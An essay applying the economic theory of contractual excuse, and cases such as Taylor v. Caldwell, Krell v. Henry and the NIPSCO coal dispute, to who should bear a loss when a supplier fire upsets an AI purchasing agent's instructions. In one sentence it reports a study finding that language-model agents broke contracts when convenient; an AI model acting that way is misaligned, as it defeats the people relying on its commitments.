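# The superior risk bearer theory of contractual excuse and who should bear the cost when circumstances change under an AI's instructions

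## Contractual excuse and delegation to an AI agent

Contractual excuse is a legal release from a contractual duty, without damages, because of an event that occurs after the contract is made. For example, a hall burns down before a concert, and its owner asks a court for release from the booking. If the court agrees, the customer loses the hall and the money already spent on posters. If it refuses, the owner pays damages. Neither party started the fire, but one of them must bear its cost, and English and American courts have been deciding which since at least the seventeenth century. Under the superior risk bearer theory, which comes from the economic analysis of law, the loss should fall on the party that could have prevented it or insured against it more cheaply.

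The same kind of loss can arise when a person or firm (the principal) delegates a task to an AI agent, an AI system that acts on the principal's behalf. Suppose an importer tells an AI purchasing agent to buy 500 units from a named supplier for at most $40,000, which is the supplier's price. Before the agent places the order, the supplier's warehouse burns down with the stock inside. Other sellers charge $52,000 for 500 equivalent units. The instruction doesn't cover fires. If the importer still needs the goods, someone has to bear the extra $12,000 cost, and in the meantime the agent has to respond in some way, even if it only stops.

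### Gaps and default rules

A contract that covered the fire and every other event that might matter would be what economists call a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives several reasons why people routinely fail to write one. Nobody can imagine every contingency, and working through the ones people can imagine takes time and lawyers. Some facts are too expensive to prove to a court. Parties sometimes leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge settle it once they have more information. A party that knows about a risk may also keep quiet, because raising it would give the other side useful information. Even a contract that looks complete may not be. In the paper's example, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The wording requires delivery even if a hurricane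 wipes out the crop, which is not what the parties mean.

When an event falls into such a gap, a court applies a default rule, which governs when the contract is silent and which the parties may replace with their own. Wirtz (2012) points out in *Revolting Developments* that the rules on excuse are defaults. A party can promise to perform whatever happens, and then it owes damages even if performance becomes impossible. Or the parties can write a force majeure clause, which typically lists events (war, strike, fire, flood) that release them. The default therefore matters most to people who, like the importer, never thought about the event or did not think it worth a clause. Another sentence in the instruction, such as permission to buy elsewhere for up to $55,000, would have closed the gap.

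### Impossibility, impracticability and frustration

The earliest of the classic English cases, *Paradine v. Jane* (King's Bench, 1647), allowed no excuse. A landlord sued for three years' rent, and the tenant answered that Prince Rupert's army had driven him off the land. The judges held that he still owed the rent. They reasoned that a person may be excused from a duty imposed by law if he cannot perform it through no fault of his own, but a person who takes on a duty by contract must perform despite any accident, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". They added that a tenant who keeps the accidental profits of land should also bear its accidental losses.

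In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), Taylor and a partner had agreed to hire the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days of concerts at £100 a day. Six days before the first concert, an accidental fire destroyed the hall, and they sued the owners for what they had spent on advertising and preparation. Justice Blackburn considered whether that loss should fall on the owners. He kept the old rule for absolute promises but found an implied condition in this contract that the hall would go on existing. Both sides had contracted on that basis, and people making such contracts would generally agree to the condition if someone brought it to their minds. The fire therefore released both sides, and the hirers bore the loss of the money they had already spent.

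Forty years later, the Court of Appeal extended the idea in *Krell v. Henry* (1903) to a contract that both sides could still perform. Henry had hired rooms in Pall Mall for two days, at £75, to watch the coronation processions, which did not take place on those days because the king fell ill. The court released Henry from paying the outstanding £50 because both parties had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract, although their letters never mentioned them. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams contrasted this with hiring a cab at a high price to go to the Derby. Any other cab would do as well, so the race is not the foundation of that contract and its cancellation would not end it. Krell's counsel had objected that a ruling for Henry would make the owner of the rooms, unpaid, "an insurer of the hopes and expectations" of his customer, a description that economists later took literally.

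American law has since put these ideas into two standard texts, both of which Wirtz quotes. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on the sale of goods, excuses a seller who delivers late or not at all if an event has made performance as agreed impracticable and the contract rested on the basic assumption that no such event would occur. Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law, extends the test to any party, provided that the party was not at fault and that neither the contract's language nor the circumstances indicate otherwise. This excuse, called impracticability, applies when the party's own performance has become impossible or extremely burdensome. Section 265 covers frustration of purpose, which excuses a party in Henry's position, who can still perform, usually by paying, but for whom the other side's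 performance has become pointless.

Performance must be much more than expensive to count as impracticable. Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach* reprints a New Jersey decision, *Seitz v. Mark-O-Lite*, whose facts come close to the importer's. In 1984 a sign company agreed to do the neon work on a theatre marquee for $12,800. Within days it learned that its only expert sheet metal worker had to go into hospital. Other firms would have done the work for $18,000 to $20,000, but the company withdrew. The customer paid another firm $20,000 and recovered the $7,200 difference. The court reasoned that the work was still possible, though not by this company with its own staff, and that a loss on the job was no excuse. The extra cost was 56 percent of the contract price, compared with 30 percent in the importer's case.

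The wording of the importer's instruction allows two readings, and the cases point to a different result for each. If the importer wanted goods from the named supplier specifically, perhaps because its customers want that maker's goods, then the stock has perished much as the music hall did. If the importer just wanted 500 units, the task is still possible at a higher price, as the sign work was.

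### Instructions to a machine as an incomplete contract

The comparison between incomplete contracts and the objectives that people give to AI systems goes back to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. Their main subject was reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. The function may be right for the situations the designer thought about and wrong for others. They argued that these errors are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers, like the parties to a contract, cannot think of everything. Engineering is costly, as drafting is, and some learning problems remain unsolved, just as some facts cannot be proved in court.

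Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central example, which they borrow from earlier work on AI accidents, is a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. It learns the job in an empty room, but in use a vase of water stands in its path. The robot ignores the vase because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A person hired under a contract that also doesn't mention vases would walk around it. Courts and social norms add implied terms to her contract, and she can work out that breaking the vase would bring a deduction from her pay, a bad reputation or at least some embarrassment. A fixed rule against breaking things would be a poor substitute, since the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. They conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can predict what a community would condemn in a given context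 and weigh that condemnation against an action.

The mover can save the vase by taking a few extra steps, and the implied term requires those steps, but after the warehouse fire nothing the purchasing agent does will bring back the $40,000 price. An implied term might specify how the agent should act and still leave open who pays. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close to excuse in their examples of the hurricane, the peas, and a mover who need not finish the job if the principal locks her out, but they do not work out who should bear the resulting loss.

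Others have since extended the comparison to language models. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) define the contract as an action by the model paired with a reward for it, and treat a user's prompt as an implicit offer. This contract is incomplete partly because nobody can list every possible output, and partly because the meaning of a term such as "no harmful bias" depends on context. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the idea more literally and proposes legal contracts as a practical way to govern AI agents inside firms without relying on an agent's benevolence.

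*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested whether machines can read implied terms. The study took real contracts and removed a term the parties had negotiated, typically one setting out what follows if a stated event occurs. Readers then received the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the missing term. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers did so 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and right about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The paper estimates that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals run.

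This is good evidence that a model could guess what an ordinary importer would want after a fire, and weaker evidence about an importer with unusual needs. It is also limited because somebody had written every term in the experiment, whereas this importer never considered the matter. Arbel and Hoffman argue that many terms the parties never drafted are probably just as recoverable. That seems plausible, but the experiment cannot test guesses about such terms, because there is no hidden clause to check them against.

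A model that can guess a contract term may still not keep to it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studied language-model agents that negotiate and perform contracts. The agents left out contingencies they could have included, and broke contracts when it was convenient. The paper concludes that reliable performance will need real institutional incentives, which raises the question of whom those incentives could act on.

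### The parties, and two separate questions

In contract law, the promisor is the party whose performance is in question, and the promisee is the party owed that performance. In a delegated task, the AI's side is the promisor and the principal is the promisee. The AI agent itself, however, has no money. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on overnight mail but spends $150. If the overspending exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. Software faces no such penalty, so any sum that falls on the AI's side must come from the provider, the company that develops the AI agent or offers it to the principal. The developer and the deployer may be separate companies. Calling the system an "agent" does not settle its legal status. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the law of agency as a framework for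 thinking about such systems, but a footnote in an earlier version, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus that they are not agents at common law.

On this mapping, impracticability corresponds to a task that has become too hard, as in the warehouse fire, and frustration to a task that has become pointless. For example, if the warehouse is intact but the importer's only customer has cancelled, the agent can still buy the goods as instructed, but they will sit unsold. The fit is looser for frustration because a principal who hears the news in time can usually withdraw the instruction, whereas Henry could not simply withdraw from his booking. The hard cases arise when the agent learns of the change first or has already spent the money.

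Agreeing on who pays for a change does not settle who decides how to respond to it. After the fire, the agent could buy 500 units elsewhere for $52,000, buy 384 units at the new price and stay within the budget, wait for the supplier to restock, or ask the importer. The importer might accept the extra cost but still want to make that choice, and a provider that had agreed to cover the extra cost might still have no authority to change suppliers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic theory that authority over whatever the contract leaves open should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter more to the joint profit. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopping agent sent to buy eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food. They treat this as a problem about the agent's implied authority, and so about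 who decides.

No published work appears to apply the superior risk bearer theory by name to AI delegation. The closest is *Delegation Rights* (2026), which suggests placing responsibility on the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control a risk, but acknowledges that its formal model does not yield a unique liability rule. It assigns the provider responsibility for failures such as acting outside the authorized scope or not keeping logs. Other related work also concerns errors, whereas the importer's agent has made none. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers the contract doctrine of mistake where a purchasing agent strays from its instructions, and Fortune (2026) reports a proposal to protect users against losses such as those caused when an agent mishandles a $10,000 currency conversion.

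Applying the theory to the importer is therefore an inference from contract law, and the promise is the weakest point in the analogy. The sign company had promised a finished sign at a fixed price. A provider may have promised only access to a working system, in which case it has no duty to deliver 500 units that a court could excuse. A court could not decide the importer's case from the excuse doctrines alone, but it could use the reasoning that judges and economists have used to assign a loss to one of two parties when neither caused it and the contract does not address it.

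## The theory that the loss belongs to the party best able to prevent it or insure against it

Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, gave that reasoning its standard economic form. They saw no functional difference between impossibility, impracticability and frustration. In each, an event the contract does not mention has made the deal worse for a party, and a court has to decide who was carrying the risk. They assign the risk to the superior risk bearer. If that party is the promisee, the court excuses the promisor. Otherwise the promisor must perform or pay damages.

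### The bargain the parties would have struck

The argument rests on what self-interested parties would want from their own contract. Suppose a draft leaves the buyer with a risk that costs the buyer $100 to carry but would cost the seller only $60. If the seller takes over the risk and adds $80 to the price, both come out $20 ahead. In a 2019 review in the online journal Jotwell, Shawn Bayern describes this as the core of Posner and Rosenfield's case. Rational parties give each risk to whoever can best avoid or bear it, because they can always adjust the price so that both gain. Bargaining power affects only how they divide the $40 gain. Even a seller who could dictate every term would gain more by taking the risk and charging nearly $100 for it than by leaving it with the buyer.

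A court that fills the gap this way supplies the term the parties would have written if writing had cost them nothing. Later parties can leave the matter out of their own contracts. The rule also encourages precautions, since a seller who knows it bears the risk of fire has a reason to install sprinklers. Prance (1986), in *Commercial Impracticability*, an article on section 2-615 of the UCC, adds that efficiency is a fitting aim for a statute that governs commercial exchange and lets the parties replace its rules with their own.

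On this view, physical impossibility matters less than one might expect. A printer whose only press breaks down cannot print the job, but it may know five other printers when its customer knows none. Posner (1986) discussed this reasoning as a federal appeals judge in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* He wrote that a promisor might sensibly make an unconditional promise, even knowing that it may be unable to perform, because it can insure against failure or find a substitute more easily than the promisee can. A court, he wrote, should work out where the parties would have put the risk if they had thought about it.

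A similar argument appeared earlier in accident law. According to *Insurance Externality* (1990), Guido Calabresi was the first to argue that accident law should minimize the cost of accidents, including the cost of avoiding them. He developed the idea in articles during the 1960s and in his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident. This is the party that could have avoided it at the least expense, and if it has to pay, it will avoid such accidents whenever doing so is worth the money.

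Posner and Rosenfield can appeal to a bargain because a buyer and a seller can negotiate beforehand. Drivers and pedestrians can't negotiate before they collide, so Calabresi had to appeal to the public interest. Insurance also matters more in contract cases, because neither party to a lease or a shipping contract can prevent a war. But Calabresi warned that if insurers do not sort their customers finely enough by risk, the customers pass their accident costs on to the insurers and have less reason to be careful. Likewise, a party to a contract who has a generous insurance policy may be able to insure more cheaply than the other party but take less care of its property.

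### The test in order

Prance sets out the test in four steps, beginning with which party could have prevented the loss at lower cost. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it removes, which is the reduction in the chance of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a $500 inspection that lowers the chance of a $100,000 fire by one percentage point removes $1,000 of expected loss, so it is worth the money. A seller that skipped the inspection cannot use the fire to excuse its failure to deliver. The party in possession of the goods is often the one that can protect them, an example Bayern also gives.

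If neither party could have prevented the loss at reasonable cost, the remaining steps identify the superior insurer by comparing how well each party could estimate the probability of the event and the resulting loss, and how cheaply each could cover it. Without these estimates, nobody can set a premium or decide how much money to put aside. A party can cover the loss by buying a policy or by self-insuring. A firm self-insures when it holds spare stock, or when it adds a little to all its prices to pay for occasional losses.

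The two estimates often favor different parties. The seller is usually closer to whatever might go wrong, but the buyer, as Prance remarks, is almost always better at predicting what a failure would cost them. Who should bear the loss then tends to depend on which party could insure against it more cheaply, which can be hard to judge.

In one of the cases Prance reworks, an intermediary is in much the same position as the importer's agent. A Minnesota construction firm ordered a specially made truck from a Chevrolet dealer, and General Motors accepted the dealer's order but later cancelled it. In 1978 the state's highest court refused to excuse the dealer. Prance would probably have excused it. Neither party could have made General Motors build the truck. The dealer was possibly the better judge of whether General Motors would fail to deliver, and the buyer was clearly the better judge of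 what a missing truck would cost. The dealer could have spread such losses over all its sales by raising prices slightly, while ordering a second truck from another maker would have been very expensive for the buyer. Those two options alone seem to favor the buyer's claim, but Prance points out that the buyer had a cheaper one, which was to keep its old truck. It used that truck, with some repairs, for the whole building season.

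Prance reaches this result only "on balance", and another judge given the same facts could consider just the dealer's ability to spread the loss. The outcome can therefore depend on which forms of self-insurance a court happens to think of.

### Coal, wheat and uranium

The 1986 ruling is the best-known judicial statement of the theory. In 1978 the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), an electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal, which mined it in Wyoming. The contract fixed the quantity and set a minimum price. The price began at $24 a ton, and escalator clauses had raised it to $44 by 1985. Buying electricity from other utilities then became cheaper than generating it from this coal. Indiana's regulator told NIPSCO to buy the cheaper power where it could, and the company could no longer expect to recover the cost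 of the coal from its customers. NIPSCO decided in 1984 to stop taking deliveries, and in April 1985 it asked a court to excuse it from the contract. A jury awarded Carbon County $181 million, and the appeals court upheld the award.

Posner wrote that impracticability, frustration and force majeure "are doctrines for shifting risk to the party better able to bear it". A party may be better able to bear a risk because it can more easily prevent the event or reduce the resulting harm, for instance by insuring. He illustrated this with a farmer who sells a crop to a grain elevator before the growing season and then loses it to blight. Courts ordinarily excuse the farmer. The farmer had every incentive to avoid the blight, so it was probably unavoidable. The elevator can absorb the shortfall more easily because it buys from many growers, and blight will not strike all of them in the same season.

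A farmer whom a court excuses from paying damages still has a reason to protect the crop, because losing it leaves the farmer with nothing to sell. A judge can therefore infer that the farmer took reasonable care without investigating how the field was run. The inference is weaker when the promisor has less of its own at stake in what was lost.

Posner also interpreted *Krell v. Henry*, the case of the rooms above the coronation route, in this way. He argued that Henry surely did not mean to insure Krell against a postponement, since Krell could let the rooms again at the higher rent on the new date. Krell's counsel had objected that the court was turning the owner of the rooms into an insurer, but on Posner's reading the owner's role as insurer is the reason for the result.

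Posner decided the coal case without this formula. He held that excuse has no place where a contract explicitly assigns the risk, and that a fixed price does so by giving the seller the risk that prices rise and the buyer the risk that they fall. NIPSCO had gambled on fuel prices and lost. Prance otherwise adopts the test, but he thinks a price term alone does not show that the parties meant one of them to bear every conceivable change in cost. If Posner is right, courts will rarely reach the comparison of the parties' costs when the dispute is about a change in price. The disagreement also affects how one reads the importer's $40,000 limit, which might mean that the importer will not bear any cost above that sum, or only that the agent has no authority to spend more.

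The court separated the question of who should bear the loss from the question of whether the deal should continue. Carbon County asked for an order making NIPSCO keep buying, but Posner refused because the coal now cost more to mine than it was worth. In his example, the coal costs $20 a ton to produce, the contract price is $40, and NIPSCO can buy coal elsewhere for $10. Each further ton wastes $10 of resources. The seller gains $20 on it and the buyer loses $30, so both would be better off if the buyer paid, say, $25 a ton to cancel. NIPSCO was therefore right to stop buying, though it still had to pay because the risk was its own.

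The parties' relative ability to insure had mattered more in an earlier shipping case, decided before Posner and Rosenfield wrote. On October 2, 1956, during the crisis over Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal, the United States chartered a ship from Transatlantic Financing to carry wheat from a Gulf port to Iran. The contract named no route. The ship left Galveston on October 27, and on November 2 Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships. Transatlantic's representative asked an official at the Department of Agriculture for instructions and more money. The official replied that the government expected the voyage to go ahead and that the company could file a claim. The ship went around the Cape of Good Hope, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage, and the company claimed the extra cost of $43,972 on a price of $305,842.92.

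Wright (1966), in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*, rejected the claim. He wrote that a promisor is excused only if something unexpected happened, neither agreement nor custom had assigned the risk of it, and it made performance commercially impracticable. Watson (2026), in *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy*, still sets out the case in these three steps. The closure met the first condition. On the second, Wright declined to treat the company's awareness of the crisis as proof that it had accepted the risk. He reasoned that parties often fail to provide for dangers they know about, sometimes because they cannot agree and often because they are too busy.

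The claim failed on the third step, where Wright's reasons come close to Posner and Rosenfield's. Transatlantic was at least as able as the government to buy insurance. If anything, he thought, one should expect the owners and operators of ships to insure against the hazards of war. They are best able to calculate the cost of another route, and therefore how much cover they need, and they pay close attention to international troubles that affect their trade. These reasons correspond to the last three steps of Posner and Rosenfield's test. Wright also found that the extra cost, about 14 percent of the price, was too little by itself to count as impracticable, and that the company had shown some willingness to take abnormal risks, so the result might have been the same even if the government had been the better insurer.

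Posner and Rosenfield also consider a harder hypothetical case. A large company that mines coal and makes coal-burning furnaces sells furnaces with a promise to supply coal for some years at a price linked to the consumer price index. The price of coal then quadruples, and the company pleads that keeping its promises would bankrupt it. Posner and Rosenfield would not excuse the company. Prance explains why when he applies the test to a similar coal contract. Neither side could have prevented the increase or predicted it better than the other. But the seller knows in advance that it must deliver, so it can hold reserves or sign purchase contracts to cover everything it owes. A buyer can arrange its own cover too, but that money is wasted if the seller performs.

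The example closely resembles the position of Westinghouse, with reactors in place of furnaces and uranium in place of coal. Westinghouse had sold nuclear plants together with their fuel. In one such contract, litigated in *Florida Power Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1987), it promised uranium for the plant's first ten years at a fixed price. The utility wanted certainty about its fuel costs, and Westinghouse badly wanted the construction work. When uranium prices climbed in the 1970s, Westinghouse claimed an excuse. Joskow (1977) studied the claim and the uranium market in *Commercial impossibility, the uranium market and the Westinghouse case*, which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies* as Posner and Rosenfield's article.

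By Prance's reasoning, Westinghouse was better placed to bear the price risk, because it alone knew how much uranium it had promised in total and could have bought enough in advance to cover it. Binger (1979), a thesis, considers the argument that uranium producers invested too little because they could not get contracts for their future output, and its models broadly support the idea that more forward contracts would have led to more investment. Buying in advance might therefore have prevented some of the shortage as well as insuring Westinghouse against higher prices.

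Westinghouse did win an excuse on another part of the Florida contract. It had agreed to take away the spent fuel, which both sides expected it to reprocess at a profit of about $20 million. A change in federal policy ruled out reprocessing and left Westinghouse with $80 million in storage costs. Wagner (1995) reports in *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* that the court excused the company because the loss was four or five times the profit it had expected. The size of a loss does not settle which party could have borne it more cheaply, since even an enormous loss may belong with the party better placed to insure it.

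Claims of excuse still rarely succeed. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, found that American courts seldom excused performance because of COVID-19 restrictions, and that when they did, they relied on a force majeure clause rather than the default doctrines. This is compatible with the theory if promisors are usually the better risk bearers, but it would also happen if judges simply disliked excuses.

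### The importer's $12,000

Applying the test to the importer is an inference from contract law, and it assumes that the provider promised the goods and not merely a working system. The loss at issue is the extra $12,000. Neither the provider nor the importer could have prevented the fire at the supplier's warehouse, but either could have made the loss less likely by checking, before the order, for a backup supplier willing to sell 500 units at about the same price.

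The provider can probably better estimate how often suppliers fail, since it can observe orders from many users, but the importer knows better what going without the goods would cost. The provider seems better placed to self-insure because it can spread losses over many orders. Suppose each order carries a 0.5 percent chance of a $12,000 loss, for an expected loss of $60. A provider that handles 10,000 such orders a year would expect about 50 losses, totaling $600,000, and could recover that by adding $60 to each fee. If the losses are independent, their number will fall between about 36 and 64 in most years. An importer that places one order a year will lose either nothing or $12,000. The advantage of pooling shrinks if one event, such as a port closure, can hit many users at once.

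The party that can prevent the loss cheaply may therefore be a poor insurer. Under Posner's formula, either prevention or insurance is a reason to give a party the risk, but the formula includes no way to weigh them when they favor different parties. One way is to compare total costs, which consist of the cost of prevention, the expected loss that remains, and the cost of bearing the risk. The last is what a party would pay beyond the expected loss to be rid of the uncertainty. It includes the insurer's overhead and profit if the party buys insurance, or the expense of holding cash in reserve if it insures itself.

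In the illustration, checking for a backup supplier reduces the chance of loss from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, and so the expected loss from $60 to $12. The check would cost the provider $1 for an automated search or the importer $30 of an employee's time, so the $48 saving makes it worthwhile for either. Suppose also that the provider's losses tend to occur at the same time, so it needs reserves and bearing the risk costs it $20 per order, while the importer can add the risk to an existing policy for $2 more than the expected loss. Assume for the moment that nobody else can tell whether a party has made the check, so only the party facing the loss has a reason to make it.

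| Illustrative cost per order | Provider bears the loss | Importer bears the loss | Provider bears the loss, higher risk cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check for a backup supplier | $1 | $30 | $1 |
| Expected loss after the check | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Cost of bearing the risk | $20 | $2 | $35 |
| Total | $33 | $44 | $48 |

With a risk cost of $20, the provider is the superior risk bearer, at $33 against $44, even though the importer is much the better insurer. The parties would also agree to this in a hypothetical bargain, since if the provider took the risk for an extra fee of $38, it would gain $5 and the importer $6. With a risk cost of $35, the provider's total rises to $48 and the importer becomes the superior risk bearer. The expected loss is the same for both parties, so the comparison depends on whether the provider's $29 advantage in prevention exceeds the importer's advantage in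 bearing risk, which is $18 in the first case and $33 in the second. The parties' totals are equal when the provider's risk cost is $31. A judge would have to determine whether the actual figure is above or below that, and Halpern (1987), in *Application of the Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability*, is among those who doubt that courts are able to do such work.

If the provider makes the check and the importer bears the remaining risk, the total cost is $1 plus $12 plus $2, or $15, which is less than any arrangement in the table. A court can reach this result by applying the test's steps in order, provided it can find out afterwards whether the provider made the check. A provider that skipped the check could have prevented the loss at reasonable cost, so it pays. If the provider made the check, it has done what prevention reasonably requires, so the court moves on to insurance and excuses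 the provider because the importer can insure more cheaply. The provider would spend the $1, because skipping the check would expose it to an expected liability of $60.

Here a judge could not rely on Posner's inference about the farmer. An excused farmer still loses the crop, but an excused provider loses at most a fee on one order. The loss itself is therefore poor evidence that the provider took care to avoid it. The judge would need a record of what the agent did before it placed the order.

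### Keeping the loss small

The test described so far takes the size of the loss as fixed, but the promisee often controls it. Wagner considers this the best reason for having an excuse at all and thinks both sides of the debate have overlooked it. In an example he adapts from Robert Cooter, a builder has promised a new store, and the owner must decide how much merchandise to order in advance. There is a 20 percent chance the store will not be ready. If the owner orders nothing, he makes $500 if the builder performs and nothing otherwise. With a small order, he makes $700 or loses $200. With a large one, he makes $800 or loses $1,500, mostly in storage costs.

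An owner who bears the risk will place the small order, which has an expected gain of $520, compared with $400 for no order and $340 for the large one. An owner who can recover full damages will place the large order, because it then yields $800 whatever happens. If the builder fails, the bill is $2,300. Wagner's solution is to excuse the builder only for events like those in the impossibility cases, which leaves the owner with some of the risk and so a reason to order less. Freeing the builder from all liability would remove its reason to take care. The importer faces a similar choice when it decides how many units to promise its own customers before the goods arrive. If the provider covered every loss, the importer could promise all 500 without considering the risk of a warehouse fire.

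Losses can also shrink or grow after the event. The buyer of the undelivered truck, for example, reduced the loss by continuing to drive the old one, which is a form of mitigation. According to Wagner's summary, Bruce's *An Economic Analysis of the Impossibility Doctrine* (1982) slightly revised Posner and Rosenfield's approach by putting more emphasis on mitigation and on courts' willingness to overturn certain agreements. It also proposed limits on the doctrine that would keep its results efficient.

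Who should bear the importer's loss could depend heavily on who can mitigate it after the fire. The agent can ask dozens of sellers for a price within minutes, which is a reason to put some of the loss on the provider. But the importer may know that its customers would wait three weeks for the original supplier to restock, at a cost of perhaps $2,000 in discounts. If the importer expects the provider to pay the whole $12,000, it has little reason to mention that its customers would wait.

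## The case for leaving the risk where the contract put it

To apply Posner and Rosenfield's test, a judge has to decide, after the loss, which party could have prevented it or insured against it more cheaply. Several economists and lawyers think judges should hardly ever attempt this. They would hold a promisor to its promise, or to damages, unless the contract itself provides a release. Most of them agree with Posner and Rosenfield that a default rule should give commercial parties what they would have chosen, but they think the parties would have chosen a simpler rule.

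### What an excuse changes in a sale

Alan Sykes compared the two rules formally in *The Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability in a Second-Best World* (1990). In his model, a seller promises to produce and deliver a good for a fixed price, r. The good is worth V to the buyer. The production cost, c, is random, so the parties do not know it when they sign.

Under the ordinary rule, a seller that fails to deliver owes expectation damages equal to the gain the buyer would have made from delivery, which here is V − r. If c turns out to be below V, the seller delivers, because its loss on delivery, c − r, is smaller than the damages. If c is above V, it pays the damages. Either way, the buyer comes out V − r ahead and the seller bears all of the cost risk, though it never loses more than V − r. Under an impracticability rule, the court releases the seller whenever c exceeds some threshold, in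 which case the seller loses nothing and the buyer gains nothing.

Suppose a contract sets a price of $100 for a good worth $150 to the buyer. Production will probably cost $80, but there is a 10 percent chance it will cost $130 and another 10 percent chance it will cost $200.

| Production cost | Damages, no excuse | Excuse above $150 | Excuse above $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (80% chance) | Seller +$20, buyer +$50 | Seller +$20, buyer +$50 | Seller +$20, buyer +$50 |
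| $130 (10% chance) | Seller −$30, buyer +$50 | Seller −$30, buyer +$50 | Both $0 |
| $200 (10% chance) | Seller −$50, buyer +$50 | Both $0 | Both $0 |
| Average | Seller $8, buyer $50 | Seller $13, buyer $45 | Seller $16, buyer $40 |
| Combined average | $58 | $58 | $56 |

With a threshold of $150, the court releases the seller only when the good costs more to make than it is worth. The parties' combined gain stays at $58, and the excuse moves an average of $5 of it from the buyer to the seller. The buyer can ask for a lower price in return. With a threshold of $120, the court also releases the seller when production costs $130, even though the buyer values the good at $150, and the combined gain drops by $2. The parties could recover the $2 by making a new deal after the release, if bargaining is cheap.

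So an excuse creates no extra value on average, and the argument for it has to rest on risk. The excuse helps if the seller minds the chance of a large loss more than the buyer minds the chance of losing its $50 gain, as a small workshop supplying a large manufacturer might. If the buyer is more cautious, the excuse makes things worse. Even for a cautious seller, a threshold is crude insurance. A seller loses $49 if its costs reach $149 but nothing if they reach $151, so a seller near the threshold has a reason to let its costs rise.

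The choice of rule also affects what the parties do before delivery. A buyer that can recover full damages spends too much in reliance on delivery, like Wagner's store owner with the large order. An excuse exposes the buyer to the loss, so it spends less and has more reason to look for a substitute after the seller fails.

Ordinary damages law already provides part of these advantages. Johnston points out that a promisee has to mitigate its loss and can recover only the reliance expenses that a reasonable person would have incurred given the chance of failure.

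The effect on the seller's precautions is the opposite. Suppose the seller in the table could spend $4 on maintenance that would turn the $200 case into another $80 case. Under ordinary damages, the maintenance would turn a $50 loss into a $20 gain. That is worth $7 on average, so the seller pays for it. With an excuse, the maintenance would turn zero into a $20 gain, which is worth only $2 on average, so the seller doesn't pay for it. The parties together are then $3 worse off on average.

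Sykes uses "second-best" in his title because neither rule gets risk, reliance, mitigation and precaution all right at once. An excuse improves some of them and worsens others. Sykes accepts that it can be the better rule on balance, but he doubts that a court will often know enough to tell when. The judge would need to know how averse each party is to risk, what range of costs the seller faced when it signed, and what each party could have done about them, but the trial reveals only the one cost that occurred. Ordinary damages require information too, since somebody has to establish V. But where the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, as the importer can, the price of the substitute gives the court most of what it needs.

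### Running the comparison in court

Posner and Rosenfield's test has more parts than Sykes's threshold. Benoliel's *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (2020) lists eight factors that a judge might need to consider to identify the superior risk bearer. Camero's *Mission Impracticable* (2015) calls the test unworkable. The two parties' insurance costs are often so close that no judge could say which is lower, as Posner and Rosenfield acknowledged. Insurers may have too little data on a rare event to price it, so the judge may be comparing the costs of policies that nobody sells. The judge also knows which event happened and how much damage it did, and will find it hard to ignore this when deciding what each party could have foreseen.

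Camero also objects that the test does not consider whether the party that could have insured more cheaply did so. That party may have wrongly assumed that the other was the cheaper insurer. This objection is weak by itself, because making the cheaper insurer pay is supposed to give future ones a reason to buy insurance. It becomes strong if the parties cannot predict which of them a court will consider the cheaper insurer, because then both may buy insurance, or neither may.

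Camero also criticizes the hypothetical bargain, in which Posner and Rosenfield assume that parties give each risk to whoever can bear it at the lowest cost. She objects that the party with better information often has the stronger bargaining position too, and uses it to push the risk onto the other side. Parties also accept bad risks because their industry has always done so, because they are too optimistic, or because they will take a loss now in the hope of profitable contracts later. Posner and Rosenfield's argument about a seller who can dictate every term answers the point about bargaining power, but not those about optimism and custom.

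### Risks that nobody named

George Triantis argued in *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks* (1992) that people can allocate a risk they have never imagined by allocating a broader risk that contains it. A manufacturer that cannot price a particular war or epidemic because it has not thought of it can still price the chance that its costs will double for whatever reason. When it agrees to a fixed price, it takes that chance in return for payment. Triantis therefore disputed the courts' usual explanation for excuse, which is that the contract did not allocate the risk because neither party foresaw the event. If a court excuses the manufacturer because the cause was unforeseeable, the buyer bears a risk that it has already paid the manufacturer to carry.

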